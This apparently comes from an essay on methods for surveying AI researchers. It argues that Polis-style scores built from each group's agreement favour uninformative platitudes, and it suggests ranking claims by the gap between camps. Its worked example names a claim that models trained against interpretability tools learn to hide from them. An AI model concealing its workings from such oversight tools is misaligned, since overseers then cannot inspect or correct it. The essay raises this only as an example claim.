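
Polis's documentation describes the product formula as favouring options with 70% to 80% support in every group. That may suit a council deciding what to do about a road, but in research the least informative claims will often score highest. Suppose two camps have 100 people each. If 95 in each camp accept "Developers should understand their models better", the claim scores 0.89. If 90 in one camp and 30 in the other accept "Training a model against interpretability tools teaches it to hide from them", the claim scores 0.27. The second claim is far more useful to know about, and it may well be true.

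Agreement between opponents is good evidence of truth when their biases point in different directions and both sides have looked at the facts. Raters on Community Notes can follow a link to check whether a quotation is real. But the camp that accepts the claim about training might contain everyone who has run the experiments, while the other camp might not have read about them. The formula would still give both camps' opinions equal weight.

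X needs a single score to decide whether to show a note. A survey doesn't have to make that decision, so it can publish each camp's percentages and let readers sort the claims as they like. The platitude about understanding models comes first if they sort by the product of the percentages. A researcher looking for something worth arguing about would rather sort by the difference between the camps, which puts the claim about hiding from interpretability tools first.
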